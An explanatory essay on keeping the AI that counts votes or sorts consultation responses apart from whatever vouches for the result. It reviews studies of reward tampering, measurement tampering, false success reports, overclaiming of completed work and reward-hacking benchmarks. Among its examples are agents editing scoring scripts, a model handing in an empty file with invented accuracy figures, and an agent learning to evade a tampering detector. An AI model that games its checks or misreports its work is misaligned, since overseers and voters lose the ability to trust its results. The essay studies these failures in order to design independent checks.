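# Separating the AI that carries out a collective decision from the system that reports its correctness

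## How an AI comes to run a collective decision and vouch for the result

A collective decision is one made for a group by combining its members' inputs under a rule. Examples include elections, the allocation of school places or grant money, and public consultations, in which a government invites comments and weighs them before it acts. Clerks and counting machines have long combined these inputs. Governments and companies now hand parts of this work to AI systems, often large language models, which are programs trained on text that can read and write. The same system may also produce the totals, log and summary that people take as proof that the work was right. Anyone who accepts that proof is relying on the system both to do the work correctly and to report on it accurately.

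An AI handled a small staff vote at the AI company Anthropic and announced the wrong result. In an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs had a version of Anthropic's model Claude, nicknamed Claudius, run a shop in the office lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) recounts that in the second phase Claudius was given a manager, another AI agent with the title of chief executive, and staff voted on a name for it. An employee called Mihir proposed "Big Dawg". A colleague then told Claudius, without offering evidence, that their entire part of the organisation had voted for that name, and Claudius accepted the claim. When someone suggested changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir", Claudius apparently confused naming the agent with choosing a chief executive, and announced that Mihir had been elected the actual head of the business. The people running the project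 had to take back control and give the post to Seymour Cash, the agent they had lined up for it.

The stakes were low and the staff were enjoying themselves, but Claudius made two separate mistakes. It counted votes without evidence that they existed, and it decided a question that nobody had put to a vote. The second mistake exposed the problem because the outcome was absurd. If Claudius had declared "Big Dawg" the winning name with the same lack of evidence, nobody would have had much reason to check.

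### From ballots to published evidence

Suppose a town asks its residents to choose between a footbridge and a playground. Residents return 10,000 paper ballots, which are the inputs. Under the rule, each ballot with one clear mark counts as one vote, and the project with more votes wins. An AI system reads scans of the ballots and reports 5,200 votes for the footbridge and 4,800 for the playground.

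The AI here is the executor, the system that applies the rule to the inputs and produces the result. The reporter is the system or body that states that the result is correct and publishes the evidence. In the town, that evidence might be a total for each project, a log with one line per ballot and a page on how the AI treated unclear marks. The checker is the person, body or program that tests the result. One party can fill several of these roles. If the town lets the AI write the log and the explanation, the executor is also the reporter. Little changes if the town clerk signs the AI's figures and passes them on, because the evidence still comes only from the AI.

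If the AI misreads a faint mark for the playground as a mark for the footbridge, the log records a footbridge vote on that line, and the total and summary repeat the error. A resident who adds up the whole log will still get exactly 5,200 and 4,800, but this only checks the arithmetic. Checking whether the AI read the ballots correctly requires the paper ballots themselves.

The footbridge leads by 400 votes. Each footbridge ballot misread as a vote for the playground narrows the gap by two, so misreading 200 ballots, or 2% of the total, would produce a tie, and one more would reverse the result. A ballot that the AI skips or counts twice changes the gap by only one. Those errors also tend to change the total number of ballots counted, which makes them easier to notice than misread ballots, which leave the total at 10,000.

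The direction of the errors matters as much as their number. If an AI misread one ballot in ten at random, equally in both directions, it would turn a true count of 5,200 to 4,800 into roughly 5,160 to 4,840 and still name the right winner. But if every misreading favoured the footbridge, 201 of them would be enough to report it as the winner of a vote it had lost. We therefore can't tell whether the outcome is right from a single accuracy figure for the AI.

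### Where AI does this work in late 2026

Sorting consultation responses is the most established use. The British government built a tool called Consult, which groups free-text responses into themes. Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* describes its first live use, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Scottish officials also read every response themselves. Consult later sorted over 50,000 responses submitted as evidence for an overhaul of the water sector. This took around two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking, according to government figures reported by Stokel-Walker (2026) in *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* The Department for Transport has used its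 own tool on a national transport strategy and on the rules for booking driving tests, according to Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias*.

A consultation has no fixed rule for turning comments into an outcome, and ministers can ignore what they hear. But they hear largely what the tool has picked out. Stokel-Walker argues that once officials use such tools for consequential decisions, the method of filtering becomes part of the decision.

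Canada went further in letting one institution, with its AI pipeline, both do the sorting and vouch for it. In October 2025 its innovation ministry, ISED, asked the public what should go into a national AI strategy. More than 11,300 participants gave over 64,600 responses to 26 questions. By the account in ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), the ministry analysed them with survey software and with a pipeline of its own that used language models from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to identify common themes. It then published the summary. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* noted that the ministry cited human review at several stages and a success rate of at least 90% in categorising responses, without publishing the prompts or explaining what counted as success. Nor did the summary give the number of people who held each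 view. (Applied to the town's ballots, a 90% standard would allow 1,000 misreadings, five times what a tie requires.)

Outsiders did the checking. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* counted keywords in the submissions and found a divided public. In *An Illusion of Consensus*, the law professor Geist (2026) examined the 32 papers from the government's expert group, which the government had both summarised with AI and posted in full. He found that the summary had softened the experts' blunt advice and made them seem to agree more than they did. Geist also used AI summaries in his comparison, so his finding is suggestive rather than conclusive, but anyone can check it against the papers.

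Software also helps to judge signatures, which can determine whose ballot is accepted or which candidate gets on the ballot before any counting starts. Ten counties in North Carolina piloted it on absentee ballots in 2024, with no effect on whether a ballot counted. The program failed to match about 11% of signatures, and human reviewers approved most of those it had flagged, according to a 2026 opinion piece in Common Dreams. In Arizona, private litigants do the initial checking of candidates' petition signatures, and some of their lawyers use automated review. Arizona Capitol Times' *Automated petition review* (2026) reported that faulty software led to the dismissal of four such lawsuits in 2024, and that law firms planned to use software again in 2026. Signatures from past elections can also be reviewed this way. *FBI looked at using AI to review 2020 ballot signatures* (Clark and Kohler,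 2026) set the bureau's interest within President Trump's effort to discredit the 2020 result. When an interested party runs a signature check, there is also the question of who verifies that check.

There is less evidence on allocating public resources. Conventional matching programs have used fixed formulas to assign school places for years, but the work with language models is closer to research. One line of research tests whether AI representatives could stand in for residents who don't vote in participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget.

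Apparently no general AI model, of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude, has counted the votes in a public election, but the evidence is not conclusive. The most direct statement, that AI "is not yet counting votes", comes from the same opinion piece in Common Dreams, which concerns the United States and is not based on a survey of election offices. *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework* (Fernández Gibaja, 2025) reported that nearly one in three electoral authorities already use AI in some form. However, *From pilot to policy*, published by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, describes most of the applications as low-risk. Australia's electoral commission, the AEC, states that its staff carry out voting and counting manually. South Africa's commission is exploring character recognition for the result forms that polling staff fill in by hand,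 according to International IDEA's *Country Profile* of South Africa.

Albania has come closest. In a 2025 mayoral election, it tested image-analysis software that read ballots alongside the ordinary hand count. That software was built for one purpose, and simpler ballot scanners are common in American elections. Codewords, however, advertises an *Election Ballot Scanner* that uses a general OpenAI model to tally scanned paper ballots, with "no need to double-check by hand". The sales page shows only that the product exists, but a club or residents' association could use it without the outside scrutiny that a public election attracts.

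### Three causes of a wrong result with a clean report

The Albanian trial shows how errors can enter a count without anyone intending harm. Polling staff held each ballot up for the software to scan. International IDEA's *Country Profile* of Albania explains that late in the evening, when staff were tired and hurried, the system began to record votes twice. It also missed valid ballots, some because a tick was slightly too large and others because handling had worn away lines that the software relied on. The double counting stopped only when supervisors stood by to make sure that staff held each ballot up for long enough. The final output matched the hand count almost completely, but without that supervision the extra votes would have gone into the total and looked like any others.

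Language models can also make another kind of honest error by reporting events that never happened. Lewis-Kraus gives an example in *What Is Claude?* from the first phase of Project Vend. Claudius told Andon Labs that it had telephoned the firm's main office to complain, but the firm had no main office. Claudius then said it had visited 742 Evergreen Terrace in person, which is the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon. An invented entry in the town's log recording a second look at ballot 3,117 would be much harder to spot.

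When an outsider manipulates a decision, the executor may apply the rule faithfully to corrupted inputs. The colleague who vouched for a whole department's votes corrupted Claudius's inputs with one message. In a 2023 British consultation on tobacco and vaping, officials classed 90,835 of 118,756 responses as fraudulent, and all but two of these chose the same option against restrictions on disposable vapes, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Bots Made Up 76% Of Responses*. Among the remaining responses, 79.6% favoured restrictions, but support would have been roughly 19% if the fraudulent ones had been counted. AI's role is less certain than the headline suggests. *The UK Tobacco and Vapes Bill (2023/4)*, a study of industry lobbying, refers only to around 90,000 "suspected bots", and the heavily duplicated wording is equally consistent with a simple script.

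The remaining cause is an executor that shapes the evidence. This is a form of reward tampering, in which an agent influences the process that produces its reward instead of doing the task the reward was meant to measure. If the town's contractor trains the AI to leave few ballots marked "unclear" and to produce a log that agrees with the totals, the AI can score well on both counts by entering a confident vote for every ballot it can't read. Those false entries result from what training rewarded, not from false ballots or a mistake. Nothing in the public record of the cases above points to this cause, but an executor that shaped the evidence would also leave a clean report.

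The town may see the same 5,200 to 4,800 result and tidy log whether the AI misread faint marks, someone slipped forged ballots into the box or the AI filled gaps with invented votes. Comparing the report with something the executor did not produce is a safeguard that works without first identifying the cause. After the November 2026 election, officials in Fulton County, Georgia, set out to match the number of physical ballots against the voting machines' totals, and had to investigate any mismatch before finalising the results. CBS News' *Fulton County election officials begin post-election review* (2026) reported that two scanners had malfunctioned during early voting and that the county had identified 1,069 ballots for possible rescanning. The matching works the same way for a jammed scanner as for one that someone has tampered with. Comparing numbers alone will catch skipped and doubled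 ballots, but someone has to look at the marks to find misread ones.

A recount would not have helped with the vaping consultation either, because it would have included all 90,835 fraudulent entries. Officials found them through their duplicated wording and because they arrived at high frequency from a small cluster of internet addresses. In the Anthropic vote, a list of who had voted and for what, kept by someone other than the person making the claim, would have allowed the same kind of check. The safeguard is still to check a claim against a record that the party making it did not write, but here it applies a step earlier, to the inputs.

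The causes differ in how hard they are to catch. Errors from faint marks on ballots aren't placed to avoid inspection, but a forger, or an AI trained to pass inspection, may put errors where nobody will look. If the town's AI picks the ballots for the checker to examine, the check might still reveal a scanner fault but would be close to useless against an executor that shapes the evidence. A check designed for that harder case, in which the checker chooses the ballots and reads them from the paper, will also catch the faint marks. Because a check designed for honest mistakes can't be relied on to catch deliberate evasion, there is reason to design for the harder case even where everyone involved expects only honest mistakes.

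## Why the executor's own report is weak evidence

A report supports a result only to the extent that it would have looked different had the result been wrong. Suppose the town's AI always publishes a clean report naming the footbridge when the footbridge has won, but also publishes the same report after four out of five playground wins. A resident who thought the two projects equally likely to win should, after reading that report, put the chance that the footbridge won at about 56%. If only one in twenty playground wins produced such a report, the chance would be about 95%. Training can make such false reports more common. Researchers have also begun to measure how often AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in many steps, report that they succeeded when they didn't.

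### When changing the measure pays

In reinforcement learning, a training program gives an agent a numerical reward and adjusts the agent towards behaviour that earns more of it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the task that the designers intend from the reward that the agent receives. The reward comes from a reward process, which consists of a function, usually a computer program, that turns information about the world into a number, and the sensors or records that supply the information. Reward tampering means interfering with this process. An agent can tamper with the function, for example by rewriting its code, or with the function's input. In a hypothetical case of false input, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

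The definition leaves out measures that were bad from the start. If the contractor rewarded the town's AI for ballots read per minute and the AI rushed, the contractor would have chosen a poor measure, but the AI would not have interfered with it.

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out when an agent has an incentive to tamper. The diagrams have squares for the agent's decisions, diamonds for rewards, circles for anything else that matters, and arrows from causes to effects. An agent can gain by changing something only if a chain of arrows leads from one of its decisions, through that thing, to a reward. A diagram can therefore rule out an incentive, but it can't prove that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing can affect another. For example, an agent gains nothing by rewriting a reward function that already gives the maximum reward in every situation,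 even though the arrows are there.

The running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks at first. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent set the value of rocks and diamonds itself. An agent that maximises the reward it receives will make both valuable and then push both into the goal area.

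The remedies break the chain. Designers can have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, so that rewriting the function can't make a plan look better. But an agent that foresees how a new function would change its later behaviour may protect the current one from correction. In the grid, it would avoid the user and go on collecting rocks. An agent that plans as if its function will never change has no reason to cause or prevent a change. Designers can also put the goal beyond the agent's influence by having the agent treat what users tell it as evidence about a fixed goal, or work out what they would have told it had it followed a harmless set routine. To guard against false input, designers can base the reward on the agent's whole history of actions and observations, or on its internal estimate of the state of the world. These remedies rest on assumptions, such as that the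 reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions.

Everitt and colleagues are less hopeful about locking the reward process away, because a capable enough agent may find a way round most defences. This is a problem for a town, which buys its AI ready-made and can't redesign how the AI learns, so it has little else to rely on besides locks, outside records and paper.

### Scoring an action that the agent did not take

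The closest formal analogue to separating the executor from the reporter is a training method called decoupled approval. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) assumes that the agent can influence every feedback channel. In ordinary training, the agent takes an action and receives a score for that same action. If the action also corrupts the feedback in a way that raises its own score, training makes the agent more likely to repeat it.

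Under decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from its current range of behaviour. It carries out one and asks a supervisor to rate the other, and training uses only that rating. Suppose the supervisor rates honest work 1 and tampering 0, and an act of tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. In ordinary training, tampering gets 0 + 10 = 10 and honest work gets 1. Under decoupled approval, if the agent tampers half the time, the extra 10 is equally likely to fall on a rating of honest work or of tampering, so it adds 5 to each on average. Honest work then averages 6 and tampering 5, which preserves the original difference of 1. Uesato and colleagues prove the general version, provided that the corruption adds the same amount whichever action is being rated.

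They tested the method in a 3D simulation in which an agent collects apples. The simulation stores the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push or throw. Each range in the table covers two learning algorithms.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the real task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
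| Approval of the action taken | 18–26% | 9.5–13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6–12% | 11.9–13.7 |
| Reward kept out of the agent's reach | 6% | 14.8 |

The bottom row is the benchmark, because its agent had nothing to gain from the blocks and still disturbed them in 6% of episodes. Decoupled approval came close to that level, but the simulated supervisor took its ratings from the agent in the bottom row, so the experiment started with trustworthy feedback. A real supervisor would have to know which actions are good in the long run.

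The detector's results are more worrying for anyone who plans to inspect an AI's reports for signs of trouble. The detector caught every episode of tampering by a standard agent it had not seen before. But when Uesato and colleagues used its output to train a new agent, that agent learned to nudge each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the cut-off. A check that works well on an executor's past reports may stop working once its results are used to train the executor.

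### How far the analogy fits the town count

In the town, the AI's actions are reading ballots and writing the log. The contractor's scoring formula is the reward function, and its inputs are the log, the totals and the share of ballots marked "unclear". Because the AI writes those inputs, its actions can change its score regardless of what is on the ballots. The contractor could prevent this by having clerks read a random batch of ballots and scoring the AI on how often it agrees with them, so that nothing the AI wrote in its log would affect the score.

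Decoupled approval is an imperfect fit here because its proof assumes that corruption affects every question alike. An AI that writes one log line for each of 10,000 ballots can falsify only the line that covers its own misreading. Rating a random sample of log lines doesn't help if the AI wrote each line to look right. The town has to get its information about the ballots from a source other than the AI.

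A larger limit of the analogy is that a deployed counter normally earns no reward while it runs. The contractor has finished training it, and a good report on election night doesn't change it. Everitt and colleagues model agents that learn while they act, and expect only that many of their results carry over in some form to agents that gather data and learn in separate phases. The incentive returns if the contractor trains the next version on the reports, or if the town uses them to compare rival systems or to decide whether to renew the contract. Selection can lead to misleading reports without any scheming by the AI. For example, a town that tries five systems and keeps the one with the fewest "unclear" ballots may have picked the one that guesses most readily. Habits from training can also persist in a counter that has stopped learning.

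The executor's report is weak evidence even when no one has an incentive to misreport, because anything that causes a ballot to be misread also makes the log entry about it wrong. Reported figures can also be off for more mundane reasons. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) ran control episodes in which the agent changed no files. The score from the ordinary evaluation script still differed from a trusted reference score in 7 of 120 episodes with one model and 4 of 120 with another. They classed these mismatches as inconclusive rather than as tampering. A town that compares two counts should expect some mismatches like these and should not treat every one as a sign of tampering.

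Publishing more evidence helps less than it seems to if the same party produces all of it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) uses the term measurement tampering for cases where an AI subverts several measurements at once to make the outcome look good. In one of its test sets, short programs describe a diamond in a vault, a robber and three checks: how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed inventory lists a diamond. All three checks can pass with the diamond gone if a hard rock has replaced it and someone has altered the other two readings. Another set consists of stories in which an AI must reach a profit target and an auditor checks the bank's website, telephones the bank and examines the transactions. In some stories, the AI plans to forge the website and the transaction records. Roger and colleagues constructed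 these cases rather than observing an AI tamper with measurements, but the town's total, log and summary have the same flaw. A single system wrote all three, so their agreement is no stronger evidence than one of them alone.

### False success, and why AI judges missed it

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls a run a "false success" when the agent says it has completed a task but the system it was working in shows that it hasn't. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to their card, but the database contains no refund.

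AppWorld, one of the two test environments, simulates personal apps such as email, payments and shopping. An agent finishes by writing "success" or "fail" to a database, and automated tests then inspect the apps to see what changed. Advani found that agents had written "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs (75.8%) in which they wrote either status. This is a share of failures, not of all runs, and it comes from models of the GPT-4o generation, which are now old. But the figure also makes the agents look better than they were, because Advani excluded two agent designs whose reports carried no information, since they wrote "success" whenever they finished.

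The other environment, tau2-bench, simulates customer service, and the models tested in it included newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In the airline and retail tasks, agents falsely reported success in 45–48% of failed runs. Of all 9,876 runs, agents succeeded in 8,146 (82%) and falsely reported success in 616. Even if every successful run ended with a clear claim of success, such claims would be right at most 93% of the time. An agent's report is therefore some evidence of success, but much weaker evidence than its confident tone suggests.

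False success fell to 3% of failures in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of things independently of the agent. This suggests that independent checking reduces false success, though Advani treats that as a hypothesis because the result comes from one type of task, which may differ from the others in other ways.

Having another AI read the transcript and judge whether the agent succeeded is also weak evidence. Models tend to favour their own output, and AI judges did poorly when Advani tested them on the customer-service runs. Advani tried five judge models with five different instructions and measured the chance that a judge would rate a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and no combination got above 0.65. Giving judges the full task specification, which the agents themselves had not had,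 did not help.

The judges went by how finished the work sounded. They rated confident closing messages as more complete whatever the true outcome, and rated agents that admitted failure as more suspicious than agents that falsely claimed success. On AppWorld, where judges saw only a list of software commands, they took a long list as a sign of work done, although agents often looked up a lot of information and changed nothing. The best judge there scored 0.54. A simple statistical classifier trained on labelled examples did much better, scoring 0.83 on the customer-service runs and 0.95 on AppWorld. The classifier can help choose runs for human review but does not replace that review. When it flagged one in ten customer-service runs, it caught 72% of false successes, but half its flags were false alarms.

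None of the judges is a current model, and stronger models may well do better, since the transcripts contained much of the relevant information. The results are still a warning for a town, because an AI reviewer that reads the executor's log and summary sees what the executor chose to write, and fluent writing misled these judges.

### Claims of complete work

False success concerns tasks that failed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents had done the work they reported, whatever its quality. It defines overclaiming as reporting, in the final response, an action or a level of completion that the agent's own record of the run contradicts. This definition does not require judging whether the agent meant to deceive.

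They gave 12 models file-review jobs, such as auditing a billing service for security flaws or turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief. All the files fitted within what each model could take in at once, and nobody pressured the agents or asked them to hide anything. A program checked the tool records and counted a file as read if even one line unique to it had reached the agent. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs, or 67.9%. They explicitly claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs and didn't mention the gap in another 213, so 80.4% of the incomplete runs had misleading reports. This share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

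Agents touched every file in only 366 runs, so they made at most 366 true claims of a complete review. They also made 409 false ones, which means at most 47% of their claims of completeness were correct.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had touched every file. In a separate experiment, they required some agents to hand parts of the job to helper agents. Coverage improved, but among the reviews that still had gaps, 83% to 100% failed to disclose them, depending on the model. Dividing a count among several AI agents under one coordinator therefore doesn't separate the executor from the reporter if the coordinator still writes the report.

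Smyth and colleagues also used an AI judge to classify the claims in each final report. But they gave it a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched, which a program had compiled from the tool records. Advani's judges had to work out for themselves what the agent had done.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that agents overclaim because training rewards the appearance of completion, and claiming to have finished stays easy as the work gets harder. They did not test this, but they point out that OpenAI attributed similar false claims by its earlier o3 model to graders that rewarded successful-looking attempts, and responded by rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. The numbers are not general rates, because Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to demand thoroughness after finding that simpler ones didn't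 reliably produce the behaviour.

### Agents that can reach their own evaluation

Denison and colleagues (2024) published an early report of large language models tampering with their own reward. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a precedent. Several 2026 benchmarks measure how often agents interfere when they have the chance.

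Atinafu and Cohen asked agents to improve a machine-learning program and left the script that computed the score in a folder the agents could edit. The prompt asked for a better score and did not mention tampering. Agents altered the scoring in half of the episodes. When the researchers instead computed the score from a clean copy outside the folder, no tampering succeeded, and running time rose by roughly 25–31%. The models were very small by current standards, with about 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, and some of the edits may have been clumsy rather than deliberate. The rate was one half for both models, and two agent set-ups each contributed half of the runs, so one set-up might account for most of the alterations. The finding that the clean copy prevented tampering is firmer. In scripted attacks, however, protecting the scoring script did not stop an agent from reading the held-out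 test answers, and both attacks were stopped only when the answers were protected too.

Larger models interfere less often, at least on well-defined tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step jobs that contained natural shortcuts and counted the runs in which the agent exploited one. Rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train and evaluate a prediction model. Instead, it read the program that would check its submission, worked out that the program never opened the model file, and handed in an empty file with invented but plausible accuracy figures. The submission passed every automated check. A town that checks only whether the log has 10,000 lines and adds up correctly could receive an invented log in the same way.

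Thaman then hardened the environment by protecting the evaluation files, restricting what agents could read and verifying individual steps. The average exploit rate dropped from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks done correctly barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). Exploits were much more common in chains of five steps than in shorter ones, and the fifth step was the first that agents could not check for themselves.

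Agents seem much more likely to exploit a task when they have more freedom in how to do it. Huang and colleagues gave 17 models 38 research tasks without inviting them to cheat. They found exploits in 30.5% of runs on open-ended tasks, where the agent handled experiments, evaluation and write-up, compared with 2.9% on narrow tasks that required a specific piece of software. One task was to certify a model, and every AI that attempted it built its own evaluation and graded itself.

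### From office work to ballots

None of these experiments involved counting votes or allocating anything. The collective decision most like them is a public consultation. An agent told to read and summarise 64,600 responses could leave some unopened and still describe its summary as complete, much as the file reviewers did. The people whose responses it skipped could not tell from the summary.

In a ballot count, ordinary software can send the AI one scan at a time and store each answer, so that the AI never decides which ballots to open. Huang and colleagues' low rate on narrow tasks suggests that this would help, though those tasks involved programming, not reading marks on paper. It wouldn't prevent misread marks, which none of the benchmarks measured. The benchmarks also didn't give the agents a side to favour. The agents' errors tended to make their work look finished or score well,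 whereas it would take 201 misreadings in favour of the footbridge to make it the wrong winner. So the 80% share of misleading reports among incomplete file reviews can't be turned into a probability that the town has the wrong winner.

For allocations, the evidence is even weaker. If a fixed formula assigns school places, anyone with all the inputs can rerun it and expose a false claim that the AI followed it. When the AI uses judgement to assess grant applications, nobody can simply rerun the rule, and the file-review results are more relevant because an application the AI never opened can't have been considered fairly.

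The way the researchers checked the reports does carry over. In each experiment, they learned that reports were wrong by consulting something the agent had not written, such as a database, a tool record or a clean copy of the scoring script. Without that source, they would have had only the agents' reports to go on.

### Would an honest model need any of this?

Developers might train a model that doesn't misreport, and a town could then let it both do the count and vouch for the result. This seems possible because models already differ widely, and two of the thirteen in Thaman's study were never caught taking a shortcut on the standard tasks.

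Even an honest model can misread a faint mark and log the wrong reading without knowing it. It can also repeat someone else's unfounded claim, as Claudius did in the Anthropic vote.

The town would also need reason to believe that the model is honest. On harder versions of the same tasks, the rates for Thaman's two spotless models rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. Each increase is too small to be conclusive alone, but none of the 13 models did better on the harder versions, and that pattern is unlikely to be chance. A clean record on routine work is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave in a close, disputed vote. Building such a record also requires comparing the model's reports with evidence it didn't write. Someone who trusts the model because it passed those comparisons is relying on separation during testing and assuming that election night will be similar.

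Supporters of the playground have another reason to want a check. They can watch clerks read ballots, but they may never have seen the tests, and they can't tell whether the contractor installed the version that passed them.

It is still worth making the AI honest, because honesty makes the separate check easier. Suppose the AI sets aside 300 ballots that it can't read and reports the footbridge 400 votes ahead on the rest. Giving all 300 to the playground would not change the winner, so the clerks can focus on testing a sample of the ballots the AI did count. If the AI had guessed at those 300 instead, they would be hidden among the other 9,700.

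## Stating in advance what must be shown

If a town clerk announces that "the AI counted the votes correctly," nobody can check the claim unless the town has specified which ballots belong in the count, what makes a mark a vote, and which document would prove the clerk wrong. The town has to settle these points before it scans the first ballot. If it waits until the result is out, the losing side will suspect that somebody chose the rules to fit the result.

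### Five claims instead of one

"The count was right" combines several claims, and any one can be false even if the others are true. A forger can add ballots that the AI counts correctly. The AI can skip a batch, misread marks, or read every mark correctly and then apply the wrong rule to the unclear ones. An official can swap two figures when typing up the notice.

For each claim in the town, the table lists the record that would settle it and who writes that record. The table is based on the assumptions that residents sign a register when they hand in their ballots and that the clerks mix the ballots before stamping a number on each, so that no number can be traced to a voter.

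| Claim | Record that would settle it | Who writes the record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only eligible residents' ballots went in | The electoral roll and the signed register | The registry office; residents, at the clerks' desk |
| The AI included every ballot | A count sheet showing the last number stamped | The clerks |
| The AI read each ballot correctly | The stamped paper ballots | Residents |
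| The AI applied the stated rule | The rule, and the list of readings | The council; the AI |
| The town published the result the AI computed | A copy of the output file, taken as the run ended | Observers from both campaigns |

The AI writes only the list of readings. Anyone can check the addition from that list, but checking the readings requires the paper ballots. The evidence for eligibility is the weakest. Because the ballots are secret, the town can only compare 10,000 ballots with 10,000 signatures, and swapping fifty real ballots for fifty forged ones would change neither number. The town needs a sealed box and people watching it to guard against such a swap.

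Researchers who design voting systems make similar distinctions. *A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates what each voter can check about their own vote, what anyone can check about the count, and whether every vote came from a different eligible voter. A resident of the town can't look up their own ballot once the clerks have mixed them, and depends on the seal and the stamped numbers instead.

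### What makes a claim checkable

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable when it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records required, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. The records must be obtainable, and each must have a named writer, because a record's trustworthiness depends on who wrote it and who could change it. All of this must be fixed before anyone reaches a verdict. Zhao adapted the idea from professional auditing, where accountants check before accepting a job whether the criteria are suitable and the evidence obtainable.

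The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. A claim is supported when the evidence shows that the records captured every action in scope and that each action complied with the policy. It is contradicted when the records establish even one violation. Otherwise it is undecidable, and the auditor must name the missing record.

Zhao's example is a firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The version that can be audited covers only emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. Under version 3 of the firm's policy, each of these emails must be covered by a permission that names the recipient and the attachment, and that a signed-in person approved before the email was sent. This is narrower than the firm's statement because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch. The three relevant logs are those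 of the agent, the server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through.

For one email, all three logs agree. For a second, the only evidence of permission is a confirmation click in the agent's own chat window. If the server's log is complete and holds no matching permission, that email alone contradicts the claim for the whole of March. For a third, the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving its storage. Zhao treats that email as undecidable because the lost hour may have included a permission. The gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log has three, and these records don't show who sent the extra one.

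Zhao invented the case as a teaching example and has not tested the method. A town would also need to change the method before using it, because Zhao leaves aside sampling and how large an error must be to matter. If the AI misread one smudged ballot out of 10,000, that would contradict the claim that it read each ballot correctly. Jamroga and colleagues point out that machine tallies of hand-marked ballots are rarely if ever perfectly accurate, and that the outcome can be correct even when the tally isn't. A town that published only the strict claim would almost certainly have to declare it contradicted, even though it might have named the right winner.

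The claim that decides the vote is that more valid ballots favoured the footbridge than the playground. Written out in Zhao's form, it might look like this. The policy is version 2 of the counting rule, with pictures of marks that count and marks that don't. The scope is every ballot the clerks stamped on the night. The records are the paper ballots, the clerks' count sheet and the AI's log. If the clerks read all the paper, the claim is supported when the footbridge comes out ahead and contradicted when it doesn't. It is undecidable when enough ballots have gone missing to wipe out the lead among the rest. (Reading only a sample needs a different decision rule, which depends on the size of the lead.)

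Suppose a burst pipe destroys 500 ballots, and the footbridge leads by 400 among those that survive. The AI's log still has a line for each destroyed ballot. If those lines were counted in place of the ballots, the verdict would depend on the AI's own record of the ballots that could change the winner.

### Why the executor's log cannot support the claim alone

Zhao proves a general version of this point in a simple model of who writes which records. The audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, writes its own records. It may omit an action but never records one it didn't take. An independent writer, which the audited party doesn't control, accurately records whatever passes through it, and the audited party can't alter or forge those records. A "world" is one possible history, including its records, that fits these assumptions. A rule for reaching verdicts uses only the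 records it reads, and it is "sound" if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when the claim is false.

Zhao's "same records" lemma is that a sound rule can't decide a claim when two possible worlds leave the same records and the claim holds in only one of them. Suppose a checker can read only the AI's log, which has 10,000 lines, and must judge the claim that the AI included every ballot. The box may have held 10,000 ballots, or it may have held 10,050 and the AI skipped the last 50. The log is the same in both cases, so the checker's rule must return the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong if the AI skipped ballots and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, so the rule must return "undecidable".

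The coverage corollary generalises from one pair of worlds. If in every world a further violation could have happened without changing the independent records that the checker reads, then a sound rule never returns "supported". In a world where the claim is false, "supported" would be wrong. In a world where the claim is true, a violation could be added and the audited party could leave it out of its log. The log and the independent records would stay the same but the claim would now be false, so by the lemma the verdict must be "undecidable". The condition always holds for a checker who reads only the executor's log, because there are no independent records to change.

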